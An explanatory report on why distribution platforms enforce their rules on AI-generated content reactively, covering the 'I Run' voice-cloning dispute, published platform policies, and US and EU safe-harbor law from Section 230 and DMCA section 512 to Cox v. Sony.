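# Why Platforms Enforce Rules on AI-Generated Content Reactively When the Law Is Unsettled

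## Platform rules on AI-generated content and the legal questions behind them

Distribution platforms, such as social networks, video sites, music services and game stores, carry other people's content to an audience. Most large ones now have written rules on AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by a generative model. They often apply those rules only after somebody complains, sues or goes to the press. Courts and legislatures have not yet settled several of the legal questions on which the rules depend.

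A song from autumn 2025 shows how little basis a platform has for judging AI-generated content. Harrison Walker, who records as HAVEN., sang the lead vocal of "I Run" and then used Suno, an AI music generator, to turn it into a woman's voice with a "soulful" sound, according to Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race says Jorja Smith's label*. Listeners on TikTok wondered whether it was a new track by the British singer Jorja Smith. The song drew more than 1.95 billion views there across some 503,000 videos, according to Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'*. It reached number 11 on Spotify in the US before streaming services took it down, according to the law firm CMS's *AI, voice cloning, and the future of music royalties* (2026). Smith's label FAMM, the music distributor the Orchard, and the trade bodies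 RIAA and IFPI had sent takedown notices.

Spotify does not take uploads from musicians directly. Distributors license and deliver the music, as Cooper (2025) explains in *Dams For The Infinite River*. So a streaming service had an audio file, a title and some credits. It did not know:

- whether a generative model had produced any of the sound, since a finished recording need not show it;
- whose voice it was: Smith's own, Walker's after conversion, or that of some other singer who sounds like her;
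- whether Smith had agreed;
- which recordings Suno's model had learned from (CMS notes that the use of Smith's is alleged and unproven);
- how the makers were promoting the song. They tagged TikTok videos with #JorjaSmith, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025), and that evidence sat on another company's service;
- whether the same song was also arriving by other routes. FAMM says the makers used four distributors to get around takedowns, as Music Business Worldwide reports in *Jorja Smith's label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*.

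HAVEN. later re-recorded the song with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon. FAMM says this version also infringes Smith's rights, so even a perfect AI detector would not have ended the dispute.

### Reactive and proactive enforcement

Platforms enforce rules reactively when they wait for a complaint, a court order, press coverage or another outside trigger before acting on content. Proactive enforcement means looking for content that breaks the rules before anyone complains, either at upload or later.

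Spotify's rule on cloned voices is reactive by design. Under *Music that impersonates another artist's voice*, the company removes songs that replicate an artist's voice without permission, with exceptions for some parody, but the rule covers "claims we receive". Spotify says it "doesn't know" whether a voice is a cleared sample or a collaboration, so the artist or a representative has to tell it.

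Enforcement ranges from reactive to proactive. A fully reactive platform waits for a complaint from anyone affected and then judges it. A slightly more proactive platform handles complaints faster or with fewer checks when they come from parties it already trusts, such as trade bodies that send notices in bulk. It still relies on outside complaints, but it has built a channel for them. A more proactive platform has staff or software sample content that is already public or review whatever is spreading fast. A fully proactive platform uses software to scan every file at upload and block matches before anyone hears them.

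TikTok's distribution service SoundOn announced a check of this last type in April 2026, using audio fingerprinting to intercept unauthorised uploads before they reach streaming services, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). Fingerprinting compares a file with a database of registered recordings, so it protects only people whose recordings are in the database. According to one account in the same report, the database did not include the folk singer Murphy Campbell, who found AI-generated tracks on her Spotify profile in January 2026.

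Some tools combine automatic detection with reactive enforcement. YouTube has described software that finds AI-generated singing in a partner's voice, then leaves the partner to decide how to "manage" it.

One company can also enforce some rules more proactively than others. In *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (October 2026), Paul reported that the service was also filtering 50 million more tracks out of its recommendations. Complaints alone are unlikely to explain 75 million removals, so Spotify was presumably searching for spam itself. Yet a month earlier, in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (2026) had put AI-made music on a real musician's page and found it easy, so Spotify's search for spam evidently did not extend to impersonation.

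Platforms also have different legal duties. Cooper notes that US law does not require hosts to filter uploads, while Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive calls on large content-sharing services to make "best efforts" to keep protected works unavailable. Safe harbors, the rules that shield platforms from liability for users' content, add further conditions, mainly about responding to notices.

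### What the written rules say

Platforms' written rules are easier to establish than their actual practices. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms, from Facebook and TikTok to Stack Overflow, SoundCloud and Pornhub. The study took 20 platforms from an earlier study of moderation rules and 20 from a ranking of the most visited websites. Between April and June 2025, it collected 2,518 pages of policies, help material and company announcements. Two researchers checked the material for relevance, kept 431 passages from 361 pages, and sorted them by theme.

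Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Eleven had published nothing on it, and two described AI features without giving users any rules. On those 13, AI-generated content falls under whatever general rules exist. The researchers use "AI-generated content" more broadly than the definition above, to include work that a person made with some help from AI.

They found six approaches, and most platforms use several at once.

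| Approach | What the platform does | Platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Applies its general bans, such as those on scams, impersonation and infringement, to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Disclosure and labels | Asks uploaders to disclose AI use, or labels the content itself | 18 |
| Help for users | Offers labelling tools, guidance or feed controls | 17 |
| Control of its own AI tools | Limits what its built-in generators produce and how users share the results | 14 |
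| Limits on earning | Restricts or bars payment for AI-generated content | 6 |
| Extra limits on posting | Restricts AI-generated content that breaks no other rule | 5 |

Much of what platforms have done falls in the top row, where they added AI to rules they already had. SoundCloud's ban on impersonation, for example, now mentions artificial intelligence in a parenthesis. Outright bans are rare. Stack Overflow prohibits AI-generated answers and Yelp prohibits AI-written reviews because each site's value lies in people writing from their own knowledge. Only Medium, Patreon, Stack Overflow and TikTok had gathered their main rules on AI-generated content on one formal policy page.

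Only nine platforms define AI-generated content, and their definitions differ. TikTok counts any image, video or audio that machine learning "generated or modified". Pixiv, a Japanese art site, counts only work in which AI carried out all or most of the production. The song "I Run", which uses software to convert a human vocal, meets a definition like TikTok's but quite possibly not one like Pixiv's.

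Gao and colleagues also found that platforms enforce disclosure rules more loosely than their other content rules. A user who posts a prohibited deepfake risks removal of the post or restrictions on the account. When a user fails to disclose AI use, the platform usually just labels the post. Thirteen platforms say they add this label automatically, and many of them do nothing more. Five (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube) describe further penalties for people who repeatedly fail to disclose. Fourteen platforms have a disclosure rule for users, but it is often narrow. Behance and Flickr only recommend disclosure, and six others, including YouTube, generally ask for it only when the content looks realistic. Just two, OnlyFans and Pixabay, require it for all AI-generated content.

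These findings cover only stated policy. The researchers based their description of enforcement as "looser" on the penalties platforms publish, and did not measure how often platforms impose them. They acknowledge that platforms' conduct may differ from their policies, and cite an outside audit in which platforms often failed to label AI-generated content despite promising to. The data are from spring 2025, about eighteen months ago, and the sample includes no dedicated streaming service like Spotify. Google funded the study, employs one of its authors, and owns YouTube, one of the 40 platforms. Google's involvement matters less for counts of public documents, which anyone can check against the released dataset, than it would for a judgment of how well platforms behave.

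The bottom rows of the table are short because few platforms have rules on who owns AI-generated content. The researchers suggest this is probably because copyright law is unclear about how to treat training data and outputs. They did not test that explanation, but the law does have these gaps.

### The unsettled legal questions

The most litigated question is whether a developer infringes copyright by copying existing works to train a model. In the US, the answer depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, describe two rulings that found Anthropic's and Meta's training on books to be fair use. But the judge in the Anthropic case held that the company's initial downloading of the books did infringe, which led to a $1.5 billion recovery, and the judge in the Meta case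 indicated that such training would generally be illegal and that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

The first appeals ruling, on September 29, 2026, went against the developer. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the legal research company Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of material from its rival Thomson Reuters, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The material consisted of 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points of law, which Ross used to train a competing product, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Ross's product was a search engine that generated no new content, and the court "went out of its way" to say so, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Dozens of suits against developers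 of generative models remain open.

In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 directive allows copying for text and data mining unless the rights holder opts out. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU's top court, took the view that this exception generally covers the training of language models. The case, *Like Company v Google*, is the court's first on generative AI. His view does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's notice *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also advised them not to answer the training questions, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the plaintiff's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he describes some of his views on such hypothetical matters as provisional.

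Whether an output infringes depends on the old principle that copyright protects particular expression but not facts or style. Cooper applies this to a song that someone regenerates in a new genre. Nobody may distribute the new version without permission if the melody survives, but the original's owner has no claim if nothing recognisable does. The hard questions are how to treat the cases in between and who decides them. US law complicates this further for music, because section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone make an independent recording that merely imitates the sounds of an earlier one. Congress wrote that provision in the 1970s with human imitators in mind.

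In the same case, the Advocate General proposed a test for the EU. He would ask whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original. The test concerns news publishers and chatbots, so it would apply to a song only by analogy.

Ownership of the output is a separate matter. The US Copyright Office grants protection where AI tools "assist rather than stand in for human creativity", but it considers prompting alone insufficient with current tools. Cooper and colleagues explain that copyright can cover some elements of a work and not others, so a producer may own a song's lyrics while nobody owns its AI-generated drum part. Ownership can also depend on the country. They found only one EU ruling, in which a Czech court denied copyright in an image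 made with DALL-E. In 2023, a Beijing court protected an AI-generated image because its maker had put enough effort and choice into the prompts and settings.

Whether copyright protects AI-generated material may affect a platform's duties. Article 17 applies to services that store large amounts of copyright-protected work, and Cooper points out that a site hosting only AI-generated material could argue that it stores none. That argument would fail for any file that still contains part of a protected song.

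The law is patchiest for voices and faces, which are not copyright works. American protection comes mainly from state rights of publicity, which let people control commercial use of their identity and vary from state to state. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a national right in one's voice and likeness, but Congress had not passed it when AI Productivity published *Folk Musician Murphy Campbell Found AI Clones of Her Voice on Spotify*. Congress has passed the Take It Down Act, which sets criminal penalties for publishing non-consensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes. The actor Matthew McConaughey has reportedly tried trademark law instead, an approach that CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, calls largely untested. The clinic also says that under Canadian law, an "AI-generated" label does not cure the misuse of a singer's persona.

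The EU has no general right in a voice, so people there rely mostly on national personality and privacy laws. CMS suggests that in Britain Smith might argue passing off, a claim against sellers who mislead the public about who stands behind a product. Mixmag reports that the notices against "I Run" alleged a breach of copyright for "impersonating" Smith. Impersonation is a complaint about identity, but gaps in voice protection help to explain why the notices relied on copyright, which streaming services have a routine for handling.

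The last question is whether platforms keep their legal protection when they supply the generator. In Gao and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 40 platforms offered users their own AI tools. Section 230, the main US immunity for online services, covers information "provided by another information content provider", meaning somebody else. A generated image depends on both the user's prompt and the company's model, and Chaudhry, in *AI and digital governance*, expects that courts will have to decide whether the company helped to create it. The Supreme Court could have clarified the immunity's scope in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about recommendation algorithms, but did not. EU hosting protection likewise applies to content that users supply. The Advocate General would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing uses that are inherent in its business model, or that it has not taken credible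 and effective measures to counter.

Platforms' own documents are inconsistent about whether platforms share responsibility for AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues read the extra safeguards around built-in AI tools as a sign that platforms see themselves as co-producers. But Pinterest's terms, quoted in the same study, make the business user "solely responsible" for judging whether an output is fit to publish. The platform's position is weakest when no user is involved, as when Quora posts AI-generated answers to selected questions.

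### What a platform must answer for one upload

A moderator reviewing "I Run" can leave the training question aside. The streaming service did not train Suno's model and cannot inspect it, and none of the rulings above makes a song unlawful to host because the model behind it learned from unlicensed work. Rights holders tend to raise training and hosting together. When an AI-made imitation of Drake spread in 2023, Universal Music condemned both the training on its artists' music and the "availability of infringing content" (Michigan Public, 2023), though the platform controls only the availability. The training question bears more on who owes whom money, and CMS thinks any liability for training may lie with Suno rather than with HAVEN.

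A platform can determine once for each tool it offers whether it is the author of the output, and the question does not arise for a song made elsewhere. Ownership matters when there is money to pay out or when two people claim the same track. Some platforms have rules that spare them from deciding who owns the work. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit bar payment for AI-generated content, and SoundCloud approves AI-generated music for distribution or monetization only if it comes from the company's partner tools.

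A platform reviewing a contested upload must still decide whether the file copies protected expression and whether it uses someone's voice or face unlawfully. Both are partly legal questions that a statute or a few appeals rulings could narrow considerably, but they also depend on facts about the particular file. If Congress passed the NO FAKES Act, Spotify would have a clearer rule to apply to "I Run" but would still not know whether Jorja Smith had consented.

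## How safe-harbor law came to depend on notice

The takedown notices against "I Run" gave streaming services facts they could not have learned from the audio file. Safe-harbor law in the US and the EU largely depends on such notices. Someone who knows the facts identifies an item, and the platform keeps its legal protection by removing it. In the US, this arrangement took shape between 1991 and 1998, after two libel rulings made moderation legally risky.

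### Moderation as a legal risk

CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism called Rumorville. An outside firm ran the forum where it appeared, and CompuServe did not review the newsletter before subscribers read it. Cubby, which had developed a competing publication, sued over statements it considered defamatory. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York likened the company to a library or a newsstand, which is liable for defamatory material only if it knew or had reason to know about the material. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

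Prodigy, a competitor, presented itself as a service for families. It published content guidelines, used software to screen posts for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. In October 1994, an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy argued that nobody could review the 60,000 messages it received each day, but a New York state court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that its efforts to control content made it a publisher, responsible for users' posts much as a newspaper is for its letters page.

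Together, the two rulings gave online services a legal reason to leave their users' posts alone. Congress wanted services to moderate, so it passed Section 230 in 1996. The accompanying report named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision Congress meant to overrule. One provision bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Another protects a service that, in good faith, removes material it considers objectionable.

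The courts soon extended this immunity to services that had received complaints. An anonymous prankster posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and the advertisements listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained repeatedly, then sued the company for acting too slowly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit ruled against him. It reasoned that liability after notice would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about and discourage them from screening posts themselves, since screening might give them knowledge that made them liable. For libel and many other claims, then, a US platform may moderate proactively, reactively or not at all.

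Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property law, so it gives platforms no immunity from federal copyright claims. Appeals courts disagree about whether it blocks claims under state rights of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exclusion covers only federal intellectual property law, so Section 230 can still block a state publicity claim. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that a newscaster could bring such a claim over a photograph of her in online advertisements. A federal court in Philadelphia could therefore let a singer sue a platform over a clone of her voice, while one in Los Angeles would dismiss the same claim.

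### What section 512 requires of a host

Copyright law had its own early case about notice. A former Scientology minister used a small bulletin board to post church writings to a newsgroup. The bulletin board connected to the internet through Netcom, an access provider. In 1995, Judge Ronald Whyte held that the automatic copying by Netcom's computers did not make Netcom itself an infringer. But Netcom might be liable for contributing to the infringement if it had learned of the posts from the church's complaint and done nothing. CALI's *DMCA Safe Harbors*, a chapter from an online law casebook, treats this as one of the seminal decisions on copyright and the internet.

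Three years later, Congress turned the idea into a detailed procedure. Section 512 of the Copyright Act, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, contains four safe harbors. They cover internet access, temporary caching, hosting and linking, as Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains. Distribution platforms mostly rely on the one for hosting, which protects a company that:

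- stores the material at a user's direction and has registered an agent to receive complaints;
- has a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tells users about it and reasonably implements it;
- quickly removes material once it has *actual knowledge* that the material infringes, or *red-flag knowledge*, meaning awareness of facts that make infringement apparent;
- quickly removes material after receiving a valid notice;
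- does not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

The phrase "at a user's direction" may matter for music services. A video site plainly stores what its users upload, but the distributors who supply a streaming service are less clearly "users".

A valid notice identifies the copyrighted work and the infringing material, and gives the host enough information to find that material, usually a web address. The sender signs the notice and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that it has authority to act for the owner. The perjury clause does not cover the claim of infringement. If a notice lacks the essential details, a court cannot treat it as evidence that the host knew about the infringement.

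Once the host removes the material, it must promptly tell the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. In it, the uploader swears to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, gives a name and address, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host passes the counter-notice on to the complainant and restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant reports having sued the uploader. Interest in a song that was spreading on TikTok may well have faded by then.

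*YouTube Exits Copyright Lawsuit Over YouTubers' Videos* (Goldman, 2026) describes a dispute that seems to have gone through every step of the procedure. A writer complained about 15 videos that each narrated a chapter of his book, *Drug Lords of Oakland*. The uploaders apparently sent counter-notices, and the writer used a section 512 subpoena to identify them. He then sued. The court dismissed YouTube from the case but let the claim against the uploaders proceed. The procedure is meant to take the host out of the dispute and let the parties who know the facts argue before a judge.

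The penalty for false notices is weak by comparison. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes must pay the resulting damages and legal costs. Stephanie Lenz sued under this provision after Universal had YouTube remove her 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. In *Lenz v. Universal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the material infringes is enough even if it is unreasonable, so careless senders face little risk of liability.

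The host's own risks also favor removal. If it removes lawful material in good faith, section 512 protects it from the uploader's claims. If it ignores a valid notice, it loses the safe harbor for that material. Statutory damages for infringement run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if it is willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A host that cares only about its legal exposure will comply with almost any notice that is in the proper form.

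Under Section 512(m), the safe harbor does not depend on the host monitoring its service or "affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity". A host may still look for infringing material, but it then knows about any specific material it finds.

### Knowledge of a specific item

Section 512 left open how much a host must know before it has to act. Any large video site knows that some of its uploads infringe copyright. If that general knowledge ended its protection, the site would have to check every upload, even though section 512(m) does not make protection conditional on monitoring.

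Viacom, a media company, sued YouTube for $1 billion over clips of its programmes. YouTube's own surveys estimated that 75 to 80 percent of its streams contained copyrighted material, but in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) the Second Circuit held that such estimates were not enough to show the knowledge required by law. Both actual and red-flag knowledge must concern specific items, because a host can quickly remove material only if it knows which items to remove. A host has actual knowledge if it knew that a particular clip infringed, and red-flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made this obvious to a reasonable person.

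The court still sent the case back because YouTube's staff had discussed particular clips in emails, which were a legal risk to the company. In 2005, one founder, Chad Hurley, worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle. Another, Steve Chen, wanted to leave it up. He said that if someone at CNN noticed, a lawyer's letter would arrive about two weeks later and YouTube would take the clip down. On remand, the trial judge again ruled for YouTube because Viacom could not show that the company had known about the particular clips in the lawsuit. The parties settled in 2014.

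By 2026, YouTube had software that could find copies of a video across the whole site, and a film company, Athos, argued that YouTube therefore knew about copies that nobody had reported. Jordan (2026), in *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc*, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, rejected the argument. Athos owns the rights to many classic Mexican and Latin American films. It had turned down YouTube's matching tools, calling the required user agreement "monopolistic and abusive", and hired a law firm to search by hand and send individual notices. YouTube removed each video that the notices identified. Athos argued that each notice also gave YouTube a digital fingerprint, or hash, that it could use to find every other copy, so YouTube had at least red-flag knowledge of the copies as soon as it received the first notice.

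The facts did not support Athos, because YouTube's matching tools do not run automatically on every video, and Content ID, the most powerful of them, needs a reference file and instructions from the copyright owner. The court also held that a match would not amount to knowledge even if YouTube ran the tools on every video. The matching video might be fair use or licensed, and no YouTube tool could make that legal judgment. Section 512(m) does not require the company to investigate a list of possible infringements.

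Jordan took seriously an objection from *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, that Congress worded the two kinds of knowledge differently: actual knowledge concerns "the material", while red-flag knowledge concerns "infringing activity" in general. On this reading, a chief executive who has read that the site is full of pirated material might have red-flag knowledge. Jordan thought this could make sense for a directory of pirate websites, but a video host would have to search everything and would never know whether it had removed enough. The court left the question open because even *Nimmer* accepts that a host that receives thousands of notices need only remove the items they name.

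The court also rejected Athos's argument that YouTube was willfully blind, holding that a suspicion of infringement does not create a duty to investigate. It held that YouTube does not gain the statutory "right and ability to control" infringement by recommending and autoplaying videos, setting content rules and removing uploads. Control requires more, such as substantial influence over what users do. Otherwise a host would risk its safe harbor by moderating at all, much as Prodigy exposed itself to liability by moderating.

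The court limited its ruling to YouTube's tools as the evidence described them, so a different technology could lead to a different result. An AI detector alone seems unlikely to change the result. Detecting AI use is weaker evidence of infringement than a match, because making a song with AI is not in itself unlawful. A notice under section 512 must also concern copyright, so a singer who complains only that a track imitates her voice does not trigger the statutory duty.

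### European rules on hosting

EU law starts from the same idea but applies it to every kind of illegal content. Under the e-commerce directive of 2000, a host was not liable for illegal content its users stored if it did not know the content was illegal and acted quickly once it found out. The directive also barred member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps both rules in Articles 6 and 8. An EU platform therefore has a reason to act on complaints about libel or the misuse of someone's voice, while an American platform might rely on Section 230.

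The Act also requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if it lets a diligent host recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A report of an exact copy of a hit song may well pass that test, but a report of a cloned voice may not if its illegality depends on a contested point of national personality law or on whether the singer agreed.

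European judges had created a problem similar to Prodigy's. The EU hosting exemption protects neutral intermediaries, and in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) the Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose it by taking an active role, for example by helping sellers promote their offers. Platforms worried that voluntary searches for illegal content would also count as active. The court eased that worry in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), holding that detection technology does not in itself make a platform active and that the knowledge that removes the exemption must concern specific illegal acts. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it carries out voluntary checks diligently and in good faith, but it must still act on what it finds.

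EU law also applies the rule of one notice per copy less strictly than *Athos* did, at least once a judge has found a post unlawful. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of such a post. The order can also cover equivalent posts if the host does not have to assess each one independently.

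Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive goes further. It covers services that organise and promote large amounts of copyright-protected material from their users for profit. Such a service communicates the works to the public itself when it gives access to them, and the ordinary hosting exemption does not protect it from copyright claims. If the rights holder has not given permission, the service is liable unless it shows that it:

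1. made best efforts to get permission;
2. made best efforts, to high professional standards, to keep out specific works for which rights holders had supplied the necessary information;
3. acted quickly on a substantiated notice and made best efforts to prevent the work from being uploaded again.

The third duty is what lawyers call staydown, which Athos wanted from YouTube. Services less than three years old with turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

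Article 17 is only a partial exception to the reliance on notice. A service's duty to keep a work off its platform begins when the rights holder supplies information about it, so notice is still needed, but earlier. Article 17 also rules out general monitoring and protects quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche. The Court of Justice upheld it in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), acknowledging that large services would need automatic recognition tools. The court added that a service need not block material if it would have to make an independent legal assessment to find it unlawful. Reference files suit exact copies but are less useful against a new AI-generated song in the style of an old one, and Article 17 does not cover voices.

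The largest departure came from data protection law. In 2018, an unknown person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Russmedia had done what ordinary hosting rules required.

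In December 2025, the Court of Justice held that the marketplace had not done enough. The marketplace published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms gave it broad rights to use and distribute them, so it was jointly responsible with the advertiser for the personal data they contained. Before publication, it had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser was the person shown. If the advertiser was someone else, the marketplace had to refuse the advertisement unless the person shown had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied. It also had to take security measures against copying. The court held that the hosting exemption did not excuse the marketplace from these data protection duties, and that complying with them was not general monitoring. Advocate General Szpunar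 had recommended a more lenient result.

The ruling is clearly relevant to sexual deepfakes, because the data in the advertisement counted as sensitive even though the advertisement was false. It is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond marketplaces. A social network could argue that its terms and the way it publishes posts are different, but many large platforms also take broad rights over uploads and earn money from them. The duty to check sensitive data would probably not cover "I Run", because a voice counts as sensitive biometric data only when somebody processes it to identify a person uniquely, and imitating a voice in a song does not obviously do that.

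### Cox v. Sony

The American safe harbor is valuable only if a host might otherwise be liable. Much of that risk came from secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for someone else's infringement. US courts recognise two forms. *Vicarious* liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. *Contributory* liability, as lower courts understood it for half a century, applied to anyone who knew about an infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

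On March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory liability. Ochoa recounts that in 2013 and 2014, record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music files. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings. Over the two years, it terminated 32 customers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. An earlier ruling had denied Cox the safe harbor because the company had not reasonably implemented a repeat-infringer policy. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion for 10,017 works.

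The Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious liability, since customers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving customers who it knew would infringe again. The Supreme Court reversed that part unanimously. Writing for seven justices, Justice Thomas held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

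- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as when the file-sharing company Grokster marketed its software to former users of Napster.
- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. In its 1984 *Sony* decision, the court had protected the video recorder because people could also use it lawfully.

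Cox had done neither. Internet access has countless lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged infringement, however feebly. Knowledge alone was not enough.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new limit. She would have kept other common-law routes to liability, such as aiding and abetting, but she rejected this claim because Cox could not know who in a household or a university hall was infringing. She also thought the majority had undone the bargain behind section 512, in which Congress offered protection in exchange for reasonable steps against infringement. She reasoned that a provider has no reason to take those steps if it faces no realistic liability whatever it knows, and that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony*, an excerpt from a copyright treatise,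 agrees with her about the balance Congress struck.

The majority answered that section 512 creates only defences, so failing to qualify for the safe harbor does not count against a provider that argues its conduct was lawful. That answer fits the text of section 512(l) but does not explain why Congress would have built such an elaborate defence against a liability that barely existed. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, support the direction of the ruling but criticise its treatment of precedent and its definition of intent. Ochoa adds that the majority ignored the difference between selling a product and providing a service. Sony had no further dealings with buyers of its video recorders, but an internet company keeps serving a customer after receiving complaints.

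Sotomayor's objection applies more strongly to access providers than to hosts. Cox never had to follow notice and takedown, because it stored nothing to take down. A host keeps the copy on its own servers and shows it to the public, so it may face a claim of direct infringement, which requires no intent. The ruling also left vicarious liability in place, and Ochoa expects some courts to find that services funded by advertising profit directly from infringement. Section 512 protects against direct, vicarious and contributory claims, so Ochoa thinks hosts will still want to follow notice and takedown.

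### How lower courts have applied Cox

The first decisions on hosts came from federal trial courts early in the cases, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. The table shows which claims against the platform went ahead.

| Case, 2026 | Direct | Contributory | Vicarious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grecco v. Twitter*, March 31 | Went ahead | Went ahead | Went ahead |
| *Eight Mile Style v. Meta*, mid-2026 | Went ahead | Dismissed | Dismissed |
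| *Barnes v. Sanchez* (YouTube), July 2 | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| *Lee v. SBS* (eBay), July 9 | No ruling reported | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| *Lee v. SBS* (YouTube), August 5 | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |

Only Twitter lost on everything. The photographer Michael Grecco alleged that he had sent it notices about 111 photographs and that it had removed none. Goldman (2026) explains in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* that the judge treated Twitter's failure to respond as its own act of displaying the photographs, which is direct infringement, an issue Cox did not address. The judge also let the contributory claim proceed under the old test of knowledge and material contribution. A footnote distinguished Cox on the ground that Twitter had received specific notices and done nothing.

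The distinction is thin, since Cox had received specific notices too. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, reads the footnote as contrasting Twitter with a company that had at least tried to discourage infringement. That would be a better distinction, but the passage Goldman quotes from the footnote doesn't mention Cox's efforts. The *Grecco* opinion appeared six days after the Supreme Court's, and Goldman suspects the judge had already written most of it. In June, another California judge refused to treat YouTube's rejection of takedown requests as direct infringement, in *Art Records v. YouTube*. *Grecco* is therefore weak authority, but it still gives a host's lawyers a reason not to advise ignoring notices, because a platform that ignores them may also have forfeited the safe harbor.

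The decisions in favour of platforms also have weaknesses. The plaintiffs in *Barnes* and *Lee* had no lawyers, and eBay had apparently honoured the notices it received. Lee wanted it to keep the disputed karaoke machines off the site permanently. Goldman, in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, thinks this demand would probably have failed before *Cox* too, but later and at greater cost. A section 512 defence often has to wait until both sides have gathered evidence. *Cox* let eBay end the case at the start, and YouTube won *Barnes* without using the safe harbor.

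*Eight Mile Style v. Meta* shows the limit of that advantage. The publishers of 243 compositions, many recorded by Eminem, alleged that Meta had stored unlicensed copies in the music libraries it offers to users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge dismissed the claims about users' infringement, partly because the publishers had not connected Meta's advertising revenue specifically to their songs. The claim about Meta's own copies survived, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A company that assembles a catalogue itself cannot rely on *Cox* for that part of its business, and the same reasoning could apply to a streaming service.

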